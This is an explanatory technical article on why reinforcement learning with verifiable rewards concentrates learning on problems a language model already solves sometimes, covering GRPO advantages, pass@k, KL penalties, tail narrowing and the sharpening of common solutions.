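# Why reinforcement learning on a model's own successes favours problems it already solves

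## What does it mean to train a model on its own successful outputs?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the right ones more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the name to the work on Tülu 3, an openly released model, and counts OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models to use the method successfully, after which the rest of the industry soon adopted it.

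Checkers can compare a final answer with a known one, run generated code against tests, or do simple format checks (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). All of them return a reward of 1 or 0. This reward is easy to compute but coarse, because a bad argument that happens to end in the right number gets the same reward as a sound one.

When a model is trained on its own successful outputs, a problem it often solves yields many examples to learn from, while a problem it almost never solves yields few or none. Researchers disagree about what harm this imbalance does. The trained model may only become more reliable on problems it could already solve, and it may even stop solving some that it used to solve occasionally.

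### One training step

Lambert uses an easy problem as an illustration: find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The answer is 77. The current model samples 8 complete answers, including the reasoning. Each is a *rollout*, and the 8 together form a *group*. Because sampling is random, the rollouts differ. Suppose two of them end in 77 and six end in some other number. A program extracts the final number from each rollout and assigns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. The model's *success probability* on this problem, written p, is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. The group suggests that p is near 0.25, but 8 samples give only a rough estimate.

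The algorithm next turns each reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how much better the rollout scored than some baseline. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of rollouts with positive advantage and lower the probability of those with negative advantage. In practice, one step covers many problems, and a run returns to the same problems many times.

The rule for changing the parameters comes from an older algorithm, REINFORCE. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the current model gives answer y to problem x, and r(x, y) for the reward. The expected reward on x is a sum over every possible answer:

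J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y)

With rewards of 1 and 0 this sum is simply p, so raising the expected reward means raising the success probability. The direction in which to move the parameters is the gradient of J. Only π depends on the parameters, and the chain rule gives ∇π = π · ∇log π. Hence:

∇J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes answer y more probable. The sum covers all possible texts, so it can't be computed directly. But each term is weighted by π(y|x), the probability that the current model produces y, so averaging r · ∇log π over answers sampled from that model gives an unbiased estimate of the sum. If the answers came from another source, their proportions would be wrong and the plain average would no longer estimate ∇J. This is why researchers use *on-policy sampling*, which means training on outputs drawn from the current version of the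 model ("policy" is the field's term for a model that chooses outputs).

In practice, engineers often take one to four parameter updates on the same batch of rollouts, so after the first update the samples come from a slightly outdated model. Common algorithms correct for this by multiplying each term by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, and they cap the ratio's effect to avoid overly large changes. Lambert describes these methods as on-policy in derivation but slightly off-policy in practice.

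The raw gradient is noisy, and a baseline reduces the noise. If one subtracts a fixed number b from every reward on a problem, the average gradient stays the same, because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1 and the extra terms cancel. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the group. It subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

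A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the example, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong rollout gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the algorithm does not distinguish the steps that helped from those that did not. The two positive and six negative advantages sum to zero.

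*OR Else* (2026) notes that these figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 when computing the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator, because a group whose rewards are all equal has a standard deviation of zero. The numerator is also zero in that case, so the group contributes no reward signal.

### The source of the answers

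A simpler method, *filtered self-imitation*, does not use advantages. Researchers sample many answers from the model, discard the wrong ones, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the rest. The method has many names, including rejection-sampling fine-tuning, STaR and (with a search procedure to find better samples) expert iteration. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) studied a version with several rounds, called ReST-EM. In each round, the latest model wrote 32 solutions to every training problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, or 64 to every problem in the coding set APPS. A checker discarded the wrong solutions. To limit drift, the researchers then fine-tuned the original model, rather than the latest one, on the remaining solutions, and used the result to sample the next round. They kept at most 10 solutions per problem so that easy problems would not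 fill the dataset.

Training a model on its own successful outputs is closely related to REINFORCE. If rewards are 1 and 0 and there is no baseline, wrong answers drop out of the REINFORCE gradient and every correct answer counts equally, so the model is in effect learning to imitate its own correct answers, freshly sampled. Singh and colleagues say their method differs from standard reinforcement learning in that it holds the sampling model fixed for a whole round, while standard reinforcement learning keeps updating it.

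Supervised training on outside solutions uses the same fine-tuning step, but the answers come from people or a different model. *DeepSeekMath* puts all these methods into one formula, which defines each method by where its answers come from and how much weight each answer gets.

| Method | Source of the answers | Weight on a correct answer | Weight on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on outside solutions | People or another model | 1 | No wrong answers intended |
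| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The starting model | 1 | 0 |
| ReST-EM | The model from the previous round | 1 | 0 |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The current model | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO | The current model | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |

Which problems a model can be trained on depends on where the solutions come from. MATH has 7,500 training problems with human-written solutions, so supervised training can use all of them. Singh and colleagues' larger model, PaLM 2-L, produced at least one correct solution for about 5,000 of them, so training on its solutions left out the remaining third. They also trained a smaller model on PaLM 2-L's solutions, and it did better than when it was trained on its own. They think this is likely because PaLM 2-L's solutions covered more problems.

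Self-generated answers still have advantages. On those 5,000 problems, with one solution for each, fine-tuning on the model's own solutions gave higher test accuracy than fine-tuning on the human ones. Singh and colleagues suspect that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write anyway. It also helps to draw new samples from the model as it trains. In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeekMath* found that this online form of rejection sampling matched the offline form, which samples only from the starting model, early in training. It did better later, once the current model had moved away from the starting one. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, did better than both.

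### Measuring one attempt and many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt does not show whether a model could solve a problem with more tries. For that researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. It equals ordinary accuracy at k = 1 and approaches *coverage*, the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts, as k grows.

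By this formula, a problem the model rarely solves in one attempt can have a substantial chance of being solved at least once in many. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems on which the 12-billion-parameter Codex model had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. In 10 attempts, the model has a 0.84 chance of solving the second problem at least once and a 0.05 chance of solving the third. In 100 attempts, its chance of solving the third rises to 0.39.

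Since p is unknown, pass@k needs an estimate. Chen and colleagues draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. A tempting shortcut is to put c/n in place of p in the formula above, but the result is biased. (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so random error in c/n inflates the estimated chance of failure on average, and the shortcut comes out too low. With 256 samples, one of them correct, and k = 128, the proper estimator gives 0.5, because half of all sets of 128 include the lucky sample. The shortcut gives 0.39.

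*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator requires independent samples and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. The second condition matters when reading published curves, because when n equals k, the estimate for a single problem can only be 0 or 1, and one lucky success is enough to make it 1. A model's success probability also depends on how it is sampled. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, a temperature of 0.2 (little randomness) was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100.

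Pass@1 and pass@k at large k can move in opposite directions. For example, on a benchmark of two problems, training might raise the model's probability of solving the first from 0.5 to 0.9 and lower its probability of solving the second from 0.02 to 0.

| Attempts k | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
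| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

Training makes the model much better for a user who takes the first answer, but a user who can check 256 answers no longer gets solutions to half the benchmark. The untrained model is already slightly ahead at four attempts. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls this pattern pass@k inversion. The zero success probability in the example is a simplification. A probability of 0.0001 would give a pass@256 of about 0.025, which a test with 256 samples could hardly distinguish from zero. A fall in measured coverage therefore shows that solutions have become rare, but not whether the model has lost them altogether.

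Early results differed on whether training on a model's own answers has this effect. *DeepSeekMath* reported that GRPO improved majority voting over many samples but not pass@k, and concluded that training had made the model more likely to produce correct answers it could already reach. Singh and colleagues found higher pass@k after ReST-EM at every k they tested, usually with the largest gain at k = 1. The two studies differ in algorithm, starting model and the cap on easy problems, so comparing them does not show why their results differ.

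### Two ways to measure distance from the base model

Many training runs add a penalty for moving away from the *base model*, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probability distributions, which depends on the order in which they are compared. The *reverse KL*, KL(trained‖base), is the average of log(trained probability / base probability) over the trained model's samples. The *forward KL*, KL(base‖trained), is the average of log(base probability / trained probability) over the base model's samples.

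An example with three possible answers is enough to show the difference. The base model sometimes solves a hard problem and otherwise gives one of two wrong answers, and training then reduces the probability of the correct answer to almost zero.

| Outcome | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer 1 | 0.68 | 0.6999 |
| Wrong answer 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Correct answer | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

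With natural logarithms, the two divergences are

reverse KL = 0.6999 · ln(0.6999/0.68) + 0 + 0.0001 · ln(0.0001/0.02) ≈ 0.020

forward KL = 0.68 · ln(0.68/0.6999) + 0 + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 0.086

Pass@256 on this problem has dropped from 0.994 to 0.025, but this has barely changed the reverse KL, because the trained model hardly ever samples the correct answer. If all of the correct answer's probability moved to wrong answer 1, the reverse KL would still be about 0.020, while the forward KL would be infinite.

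The standard penalty is the reverse KL. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β times KL(trained‖base), so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. This direction is convenient because the penalty can be estimated from the rollouts the algorithm already generates. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, and Lambert reports that many later reasoning runs dropped the penalty altogether. The names vary across papers, and Zhou calls KL(trained‖base) the forward direction, so checking the formula is safer than relying on the name.

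### The claim to be examined

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that RLVR reinforces problems the base model was already likely to solve and suppresses the others. They attribute this to on-policy sampling and argue that the usual KL penalty fails to prevent it. These are four separate claims, and each could be true even if another were false.

1. Problems supply unequal amounts of learning signal. Those with a very low success probability produce almost no correct rollouts, so they have little influence on the update. This is largely a matter of arithmetic, but the answer depends on how an algorithm computes its advantages.

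2. Solutions to the same problem also receive unequal signal. Where the model knows a common route and a rare route to the right answer, the common one turns up more often in the samples. Training may then concentrate probability on it (*sharpening*) even though the checker values both routes equally.

3. Hard problems get worse. This does not follow from a lack of signal, which by itself would leave a problem where it was. Something has to push the success probability down, and the candidate that Nguyen and colleagues propose is *interference*: the problems share one set of parameters, so an update made for one problem can lower the success probability of another.

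4. A reverse KL penalty toward the base model does not protect rare solutions, and may favour the answers that the base model already found most likely. The three-outcome example shows how cheaply such a penalty lets a rare answer go. It does not settle what a model trained under the penalty will actually do, since the reward pulls on the same probabilities.

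## How much does each problem contribute to an update?

The simplest way to see the effect is to give each problem one adjustable number. Suppose the model can answer a problem in only two ways, one right and one wrong, and a single parameter z, called a *logit*, sets the success probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The model's probability of being right, p, is 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.01 at z = −4.6. The slope is dp/dz = p(1 − p), so a small change in z changes p most when p is near 0.5 and barely changes it when p is near 0 or 1. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) used a pair of such problems in *Ray Interference* to study why reinforcement learning often stalls for long stretches before it improves again.

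### Three learning rules on one logit

Plain policy gradient (REINFORCE) raises z at a speed equal to the slope of p, which is p(1 − p). The first factor, p, is the fraction of the model's samples that are correct. The second, 1 − p, is how much each correct sample pushes z up, and it equals the slope of ln p. At p = 0.01, z rises slowly because the model rarely produces a correct answer, and at p = 0.99 it rises just as slowly because each correct answer barely changes z.

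A baseline leaves this average unchanged. It only divides the movement between correct answers and wrong ones, whose push on z is −p.

Supervised training supplies the correct answer at every step, which removes the factor of p. As a result, z moves at a rate of 1 − p, fastest on the problems the model is worst at. Schaul and colleagues attribute the plateaus they found to the factor of p, which appears only when the learner has to generate its own data.

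GRPO falls in between. In a very large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh shows that a correct rollout then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.01, that is about +9.95 for each success and −0.10 for each failure. Dividing the policy-gradient speed, p(1 − p), by the standard deviation gives GRPO's speed, √(p(1 − p)).

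| Success probability | Policy gradient, p(1 − p) | GRPO, √(p(1 − p)) | Supervised, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.01 |

### How long a hard problem takes

These speeds determine how much training a problem needs. For small steps, the time to go from a starting probability p₀ to 0.5 is the integral of 1/speed over z, from z₀ = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) to 0, where time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. We write L = (1 − p₀)/p₀ for the initial odds against success and use the identity 1/(p(1 − p)) = e^z + 2 + e^(−z).

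Policy gradient: ∫ (e^z + 2 + e^(−z)) dz = L − 1/L + 2 ln L

GRPO: ∫ (e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)) dz = 2(√L − 1/√L)

Supervised: ∫ (1 + e^z) dz = ln L + 1 − 1/L

| Starting p | Policy gradient | GRPO (very large groups) | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | 8 |

Times can be compared within a column, but comparing them across columns means little because engineers choose a different learning rate for each method. Lowering p₀, the starting value of p, from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the training time by about 76 under policy gradient, 12 under GRPO and 2.6 under supervised training. For small p₀, the three times grow roughly as 1/p₀, 1/√p₀ and ln(1/p₀). Under policy gradient, most of the time is spent at the very beginning, and a problem that starts at 0.001 takes about 905 of its 1,013 units to reach 0.01.

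*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes the same differences in terms of what each algorithm maximises. Each maximises an increasing function of p, averaged over problems. The function is p itself for REINFORCE, approximately the arcsine of √p for GRPO, and approximately ln p for a version of rejection sampling that gives every solved problem equal weight. All of these averages are highest when p = 1 on every problem, so a sufficiently flexible model trained to convergence would reach that point with any of them. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the other functions to p, and compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions in classification.

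That is a fair objection to reading too much into the formulas, which describe how fast the model learns each problem, not where it ends up. But training runs have limited length. If a run stops after 100 units, plain policy gradient will have moved the problem that started at 0.1 well past 0.5, while the one that started at 0.001 will still be close to 0.001. The one-logit model also leaves out how problems affect one another through shared parameters.

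### What "already solved" means

Both on-policy rules give the most signal to problems the model solves about half the time. The logit of a problem it solves in 90% of attempts moves no faster than that of one it solves in 10%, and a problem it always solves contributes nothing. Nguyen and colleagues write that highly solvable problems capture most of the learning signal. This is right compared with problems the model almost never solves, but a problem it solves half the time gets more signal than one it solves 95% of the time, so "already solved" has to mean "solved some of the time".

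As the easier problems approach p = 1 during a run, they contribute less to each update, and harder problems make up a larger share of it.

In filtered self-imitation, by contrast, a problem's contribution to the training data keeps rising with the model's success rate p, all the way to p = 1. If researchers draw K samples for each problem and keep every correct one, a problem contributes Kp examples on average. With K = 8, a problem at p = 0.9 supplies an average of 7.2 examples per round, 90 times as many as the 0.08 from a problem at p = 0.01.

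Nothing limits the number of examples from mastered problems, but their effect on learning doesn't simply follow from that number. In a single on-policy step, keeping every correct sample has the same effect on average as plain REINFORCE, because each example from a mastered problem teaches little. However, researchers usually build a fixed dataset and train on all of it, often more than once. Mastered problems then take up most of the computation, and the model keeps fitting the particular wording of solutions it did not need.

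Weighting every solved problem equally removes most of this imbalance. The logit then moves at the supervised speed, 1 − p, multiplied by the chance of finding at least one correct answer in M samples, 1 − (1 − p)^M. This follows from Davis and Recht's formula for M samples per problem. Singh and colleagues partly equalised the weights in ReST-EM by capping the number of solutions at 10 per problem.

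### Self-training and the shrinking tail

Researchers saw this imbalance in self-imitation before the term RLVR existed. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues repeatedly applied filtered self-imitation to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The model eventually stopped solving new problems, because the ones it failed gave it nothing to train on. At its best, the method used 69.7% of the training questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, but only 25.0% of those in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

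Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by showing the model the correct answer to each question it had failed and asking for reasoning that leads to it. This raised the shares to 86.7% and 28.7%. The hint helped much less in mathematics, where a model that knows the final number still has to work out most of the derivation.

A simpler task in the same work shows the dependence on p more directly. When the model learned to add long numbers without hints, it generally did poorly on n-digit sums until it was good at sums of n − 1 digits. With hints, it learned several lengths at once. The progression without hints also shows that a problem with almost no signal of its own can become learnable when the model masters an easier, related problem.

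*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the imbalance in MetaMathQA, a popular dataset that contains new solutions to the MATH training problems. Its makers sampled GPT-3.5 the same number of times on each problem and discarded wrong answers. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels is also the largest, yet 51.1% of its problems had no new solution, and the level accounted for only 10.5% of the new solutions.

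Tong and colleagues then spent more samples on harder problems. In one dataset they sampled until each problem had 40 correct solutions, and in another they made the number of solutions proportional to the problem's failure rate, up to 192. In both, they limited the number of attempts on problems the model kept failing to solve. Models trained on these datasets did better than those trained on a similar number of solutions from ordinary rejection sampling. One model wrote the solutions and several others learned from them, so this is evidence about unbalanced data in general, not about a model training on its own output.

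Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, studied the closed loop. They called the problems a model rarely solves the "tail", and the gradual disappearance of those problems from the training data *tail narrowing*. The four models they trained, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, made most of their gains in the first round and stopped improving after about the third. To test whether the missing problems caused this, they added a reference solution for every problem the model had failed to solve. Accuracy rose for all the models at every number of samples they tried. Because the added solutions came from outside the model, part of the gain may be due to better training material and not only to a better balance of easy and hard problems.

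*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test on models that answer questions about images. The original problems were evenly spread across five difficulty levels, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of the self-generated data and the hardest was nearly absent. Over five rounds, the share of problems that the model always solved grew, while the share that it solved in one attempt out of four shrank.

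Guo and colleagues then repeated the correct solutions to harder problems until every solved problem appeared equally often. With eight samples per problem, Qwen2-VL-7B's final accuracy on held-out problems from the same source rose from 42.8% to 45.7%. This modest gain came from reweighting the problems, since the method added no new solutions.

The imbalance also persists. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counted how often each item entered the training data over ten rounds of STaR on a set of science questions. Hard items appeared once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. Averaged over six datasets, 72.4% of the items in the least-trained quarter and 91.2% of those in the most-trained quarter were still in the same quarter three rounds later.

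A hard problem's share of the data can fall even when the model's probability of solving it stays the same. This happens if easy problems go from four correct samples in eight to eight in eight. With a smaller share, hard problems have relatively less influence on training, but we need separate evidence to tell whether the model is also getting worse at them.

More sampling helps, at a steep price. In Ding and colleagues' experiments with Llama2-7B, eight attempts per problem per round covered 52.6% of the training problems, for 240,000 samples in total. They then allowed extra attempts on the tail only:

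| Attempts on tail problems | Total samples | Training problems solved | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.24 million | 52.6% | 21.5% |
| up to 64 | 1.11 million | 77.1% | 23.7% |
| up to 128 | 1.67 million | 80.7% | 23.8% |

The last 560,000 samples raised coverage by 3.6 points but barely improved accuracy. With DeepSeekMath-7B, a stronger starting model, going from 64 to 128 attempts raised coverage from 91.5% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.4%.

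When real solutions are rare, lucky answers with flawed reasoning make up more of the successes, which may be one reason for such poor returns. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect the reasoning behind correct answers, and found 9% more flawed cases when they steered sampling toward harder items. Zelikman and colleagues had earlier raised the sampling temperature to find more solutions, but the model learned from bad reasoning and ended up worse.

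### Groups with no signal

The GRPO speeds above assume that p is known exactly. In practice, GRPO estimates p from a group of perhaps 8 rollouts. A group whose rewards are all equal gives no signal, and the chance that all G rollouts in a group are wrong is (1 − p)^G.

| Success probability | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% | 7.6% |
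| 0.002 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 88.0% | 59.9% |

Zhou, who gives the figures for groups of eight, stresses that an all-wrong group does not reward the wrong answers but contributes nothing to the update. Suppose a run visits a problem ten times with eight rollouts each, and p stays at 0.002 throughout. The chance that none of the 80 rollouts is correct is 0.998^80, or about 85%. Yet a user who draws 256 answers from the base model has a 40% chance of getting at least one correct answer. Problems like this, which the base model solves rarely but often enough that a few hundred attempts may produce a correct answer, are called *boundary problems*.

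Groups in which every answer is right also contribute nothing, and by symmetry a problem at p = 0.99 produces them 92.3% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates both kinds of group with 6,000 one-logit problems, whose starting difficulties come from the solve rates of a real mathematics dataset. With groups of eight, the share of groups without signal rose toward one over 150 steps, mainly because the model mastered more problems. Problems with a solve rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 accounted for 17.0% of GRPO's total gradient. Late in training, most groups without signal may come from problems the model has mastered, so a count that combines the two kinds is a poor measure of neglected problems.

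Finite groups also weaken the advantage that GRPO has over plain policy gradient on rare problems. Take a group with k correct rollouts out of G. Adding up the advantages, each multiplied by its push on the logit, gives a movement of

√(k(G − k)) / G

which is exactly the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When p is far below 1/G, nearly every group that has a signal contains one correct rollout. Such groups occur with probability of about Gp, an approximation that *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also uses, and each moves the logit by √(G − 1)/G. The average movement is therefore about √(G − 1) · p. For G = 8 that is 2.65p, which is proportional to p, just as under plain policy gradient, and no longer to √p.

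With the exact average for G = 8, the calculated training times from starting points of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are about 6, 44 and 387 units, compared with 5, 20 and 63 in the idealized version. Lowering the starting point from 0.1 to 0.001 now multiplies the time by about 61, which is much closer to policy gradient's 76 than to the idealized version's 12.

Larger groups in GRPO narrow the gap in signal between problems the model often solves and those it rarely solves. Under plain policy gradient, a problem with success rate p = 0.5 gets 25 times the signal of one at p = 0.01. Under GRPO the ratio is about 18 with groups of 8, 7 with groups of 64, and 5 in the limit of very large groups. But at p = 0.002 the model still needs 500 rollouts per success on average, whatever the group size. With larger groups, a fixed number of rollouts also covers fewer problems or fewer updates.

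Larger groups also put more weight on each rare success. A lone correct rollout has an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65 in a group of 8 and √63 ≈ 7.94 in a group of 64. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the rollout gets this large weight even when the model reached the answer by chance. The push toward success also comes from a single sampled text, so its peculiarities are not averaged out, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes in its analysis of noise in GRPO updates.

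Real training runs contain many problems in this region. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls it the "dead zone" and reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems in a hard set within 16 attempts. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) found that GRPO slowly learned to solve some problems whose groups were all wrong at an early checkpoint, and attributes these gains to learning on other problems. That can't be the whole explanation, because a problem with p above 0 can still produce an all-wrong group. At p = 0.05, about two-thirds of groups of eight are all wrong, and a later group may well contain a success and supply a direct signal.

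*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two GRPO variants and found that those with a larger share of all-wrong problems performed worse. This is weak evidence that the missing signal from these problems causes the low performance, because a weaker model will have more all-wrong problems whatever the reason for its weakness.

### Slow learning with perfect information

If the only difficulty were that small groups miss rare successes, enough sampling would solve it. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, show that the expected gradient itself becomes very small. They prove that, for any model that chooses its tokens through the usual softmax function, the size of a problem's expected gradient is at most

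6 · (output length) · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where γ measures how strongly the parameters can change the model's logits. With rewards of 1 and 0 the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the bound goes to zero at both ends of the scale. It is an upper limit and a loose one: in the one-logit model the gradient is the square of the standard deviation, which is much smaller when p is near 0 or 1. What the theorem adds is generality, because it covers large networks and graded rewards as well.

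To separate this effect from poor sampling, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per input, then rewarded only one label per input. For some inputs, the network had learned to treat the rewarded label as unlikely. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. Supervised training succeeded quickly on all inputs.

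For the simplified case of linear models whose inputs do not overlap, they also prove that reinforcement learning needs time of at least the order of 1/(standard deviation)², and supervised training at most the order of ln(1/(standard deviation)). At small p the squared standard deviation is close to p, so these bounds scale as 1/p and ln(1/p), as in the one-logit calculation.

The effect also appeared in language tasks. In three of the seven datasets in GRUE, a text-generation benchmark, many inputs had low rewards that hardly varied between samples. On one of these, NarrativeQA, the correlation between how much an input's reward varied before training and how much training changed it was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training. On IMDB, where few inputs had this problem, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods.

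On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.101. Raising the learning rate did not improve this, nor did raising the temperature or adding a bonus for varied output. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.537. When the supervised phase used only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning afterwards reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase.

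These experiments used small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, and PPO, an older algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation of each problem's rewards. The optimizer rescaled the update for the whole batch at once, so inputs with weak gradients still contributed less than the rest. GRPO rescales problem by problem, which offsets part of the effect if at least one sampled answer to the problem succeeds.

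## When a problem has several correct solutions, which one is reinforced?

The one-logit model gave each problem a single correct answer, but most real problems have many correct solutions. A model can solve a quadratic equation, for example, by factoring or with the quadratic formula, and it can word either solution in many ways. The checker gives every correct solution a reward of 1, yet training tends to favour the one the model already writes most often.

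### The softmax update

Treat each complete solution as one output, and give output i its own logit, z_i. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

π_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

As before, the expected reward J = Σ π_k r_k is the success probability. Raising z_i increases π_i at a rate of π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers every other π_k at a rate of π_i π_k. Adding up the effects on J gives the policy gradient for each logit:

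∂J/∂z_i = π_i r_i − π_i Σ π_k r_k = π_i (r_i − J)

The advantage, r_i − J, is the same for every correct output, but the factor π_i, which comes from on-policy sampling, is not. Suppose a problem has two correct outputs and one wrong one, so that J = 0.7:

| Output | Probability | Change in logit | Probability after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18 | 0.675 |
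| Rare correct | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.03 | 0.097 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21 | 0.228 |

The common solution's logit rises six times as fast as the rare one's, although both earn the same reward. The rare solution's probability falls slightly even though its logit rises, because the common solution's logit rises much more. If wrong outputs held most of the probability, both correct solutions would gain probability at first. But the ratio between them always shifts toward the more common one, because the gap between their logits grows at a rate of (π_common − π_rare)(1 − J).

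The factor 1 − J slows this drift as the model improves, but not soon enough to save the rare solution. With very small steps, the sum of the logits stays constant, and so does the difference between e^(−z) for the two correct outputs. These two facts determine the whole path:

| Success probability | Common correct | Rare correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.823 | 0.077 | 11 |
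| 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.029 | 33 |
| 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.010 | 103 |

If training only removed the wrong output and kept the two correct solutions in the same proportion, the rare solution would end at 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. GRPO divides all the advantages on a problem by the same standard deviation, so with very large groups it follows the same path as plain policy gradient at a different speed. Under plain policy gradient, reaching a success rate of 0.999 takes roughly ten times as long as reaching 0.99, so a run that stops early loses less variety.

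### Why the reward does not prevent this

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a reward of 1 or 0 does not distinguish between correct solutions. Any distribution that puts all its probability on correct outputs has an expected reward of 1, whether the model always writes the same solution or keeps the base model's 6-to-1 proportions. Because the objective is equal for all these distributions, the path of training determines which one the model approaches. A KL penalty can break the tie, but *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that plain REINFORCE has no safeguard for diversity without it.

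The drift therefore comes from the factor π_i in the update rule. If each logit moved by r_i − J alone, both correct logits would rise by 0.3 and the ratio of their probabilities would stay at 6. Natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how parameters affect probabilities, makes this update in the three-output example.

Sampling afresh at every step also matters. Suppose researchers draw a very large set of outputs from the starting model, keep the correct ones, and train on this fixed set until the model matches it. The model then gives the common solution a probability of 0.857 and the rare one 0.143, still a ratio of 6 to 1. A small fixed set, though, may miss the rare solution altogether. On-policy training draws each batch from the current model, so once the common solution pulls ahead, it makes up more of the next batch, which pushes it further ahead.

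### The contrast with maximum likelihood

Nguyen and colleagues compare REINFORCE with maximum likelihood, the usual objective in supervised training, on a bandit problem (a single choice among several actions) with two correct actions. REINFORCE maximises π_1 + π_2, while maximum likelihood maximises log π_1 + log π_2. The logarithm penalises a very small probability on either correct action. Under maximum likelihood, the logit of a correct action moves by 1 − 2π_i and that of a wrong one by −2π_i. In the three-output example, the changes are −0.2 for the common solution, +0.8 for the rare one and −0.6 for the wrong one. Training stops when each correct solution has a probability of 0.5.

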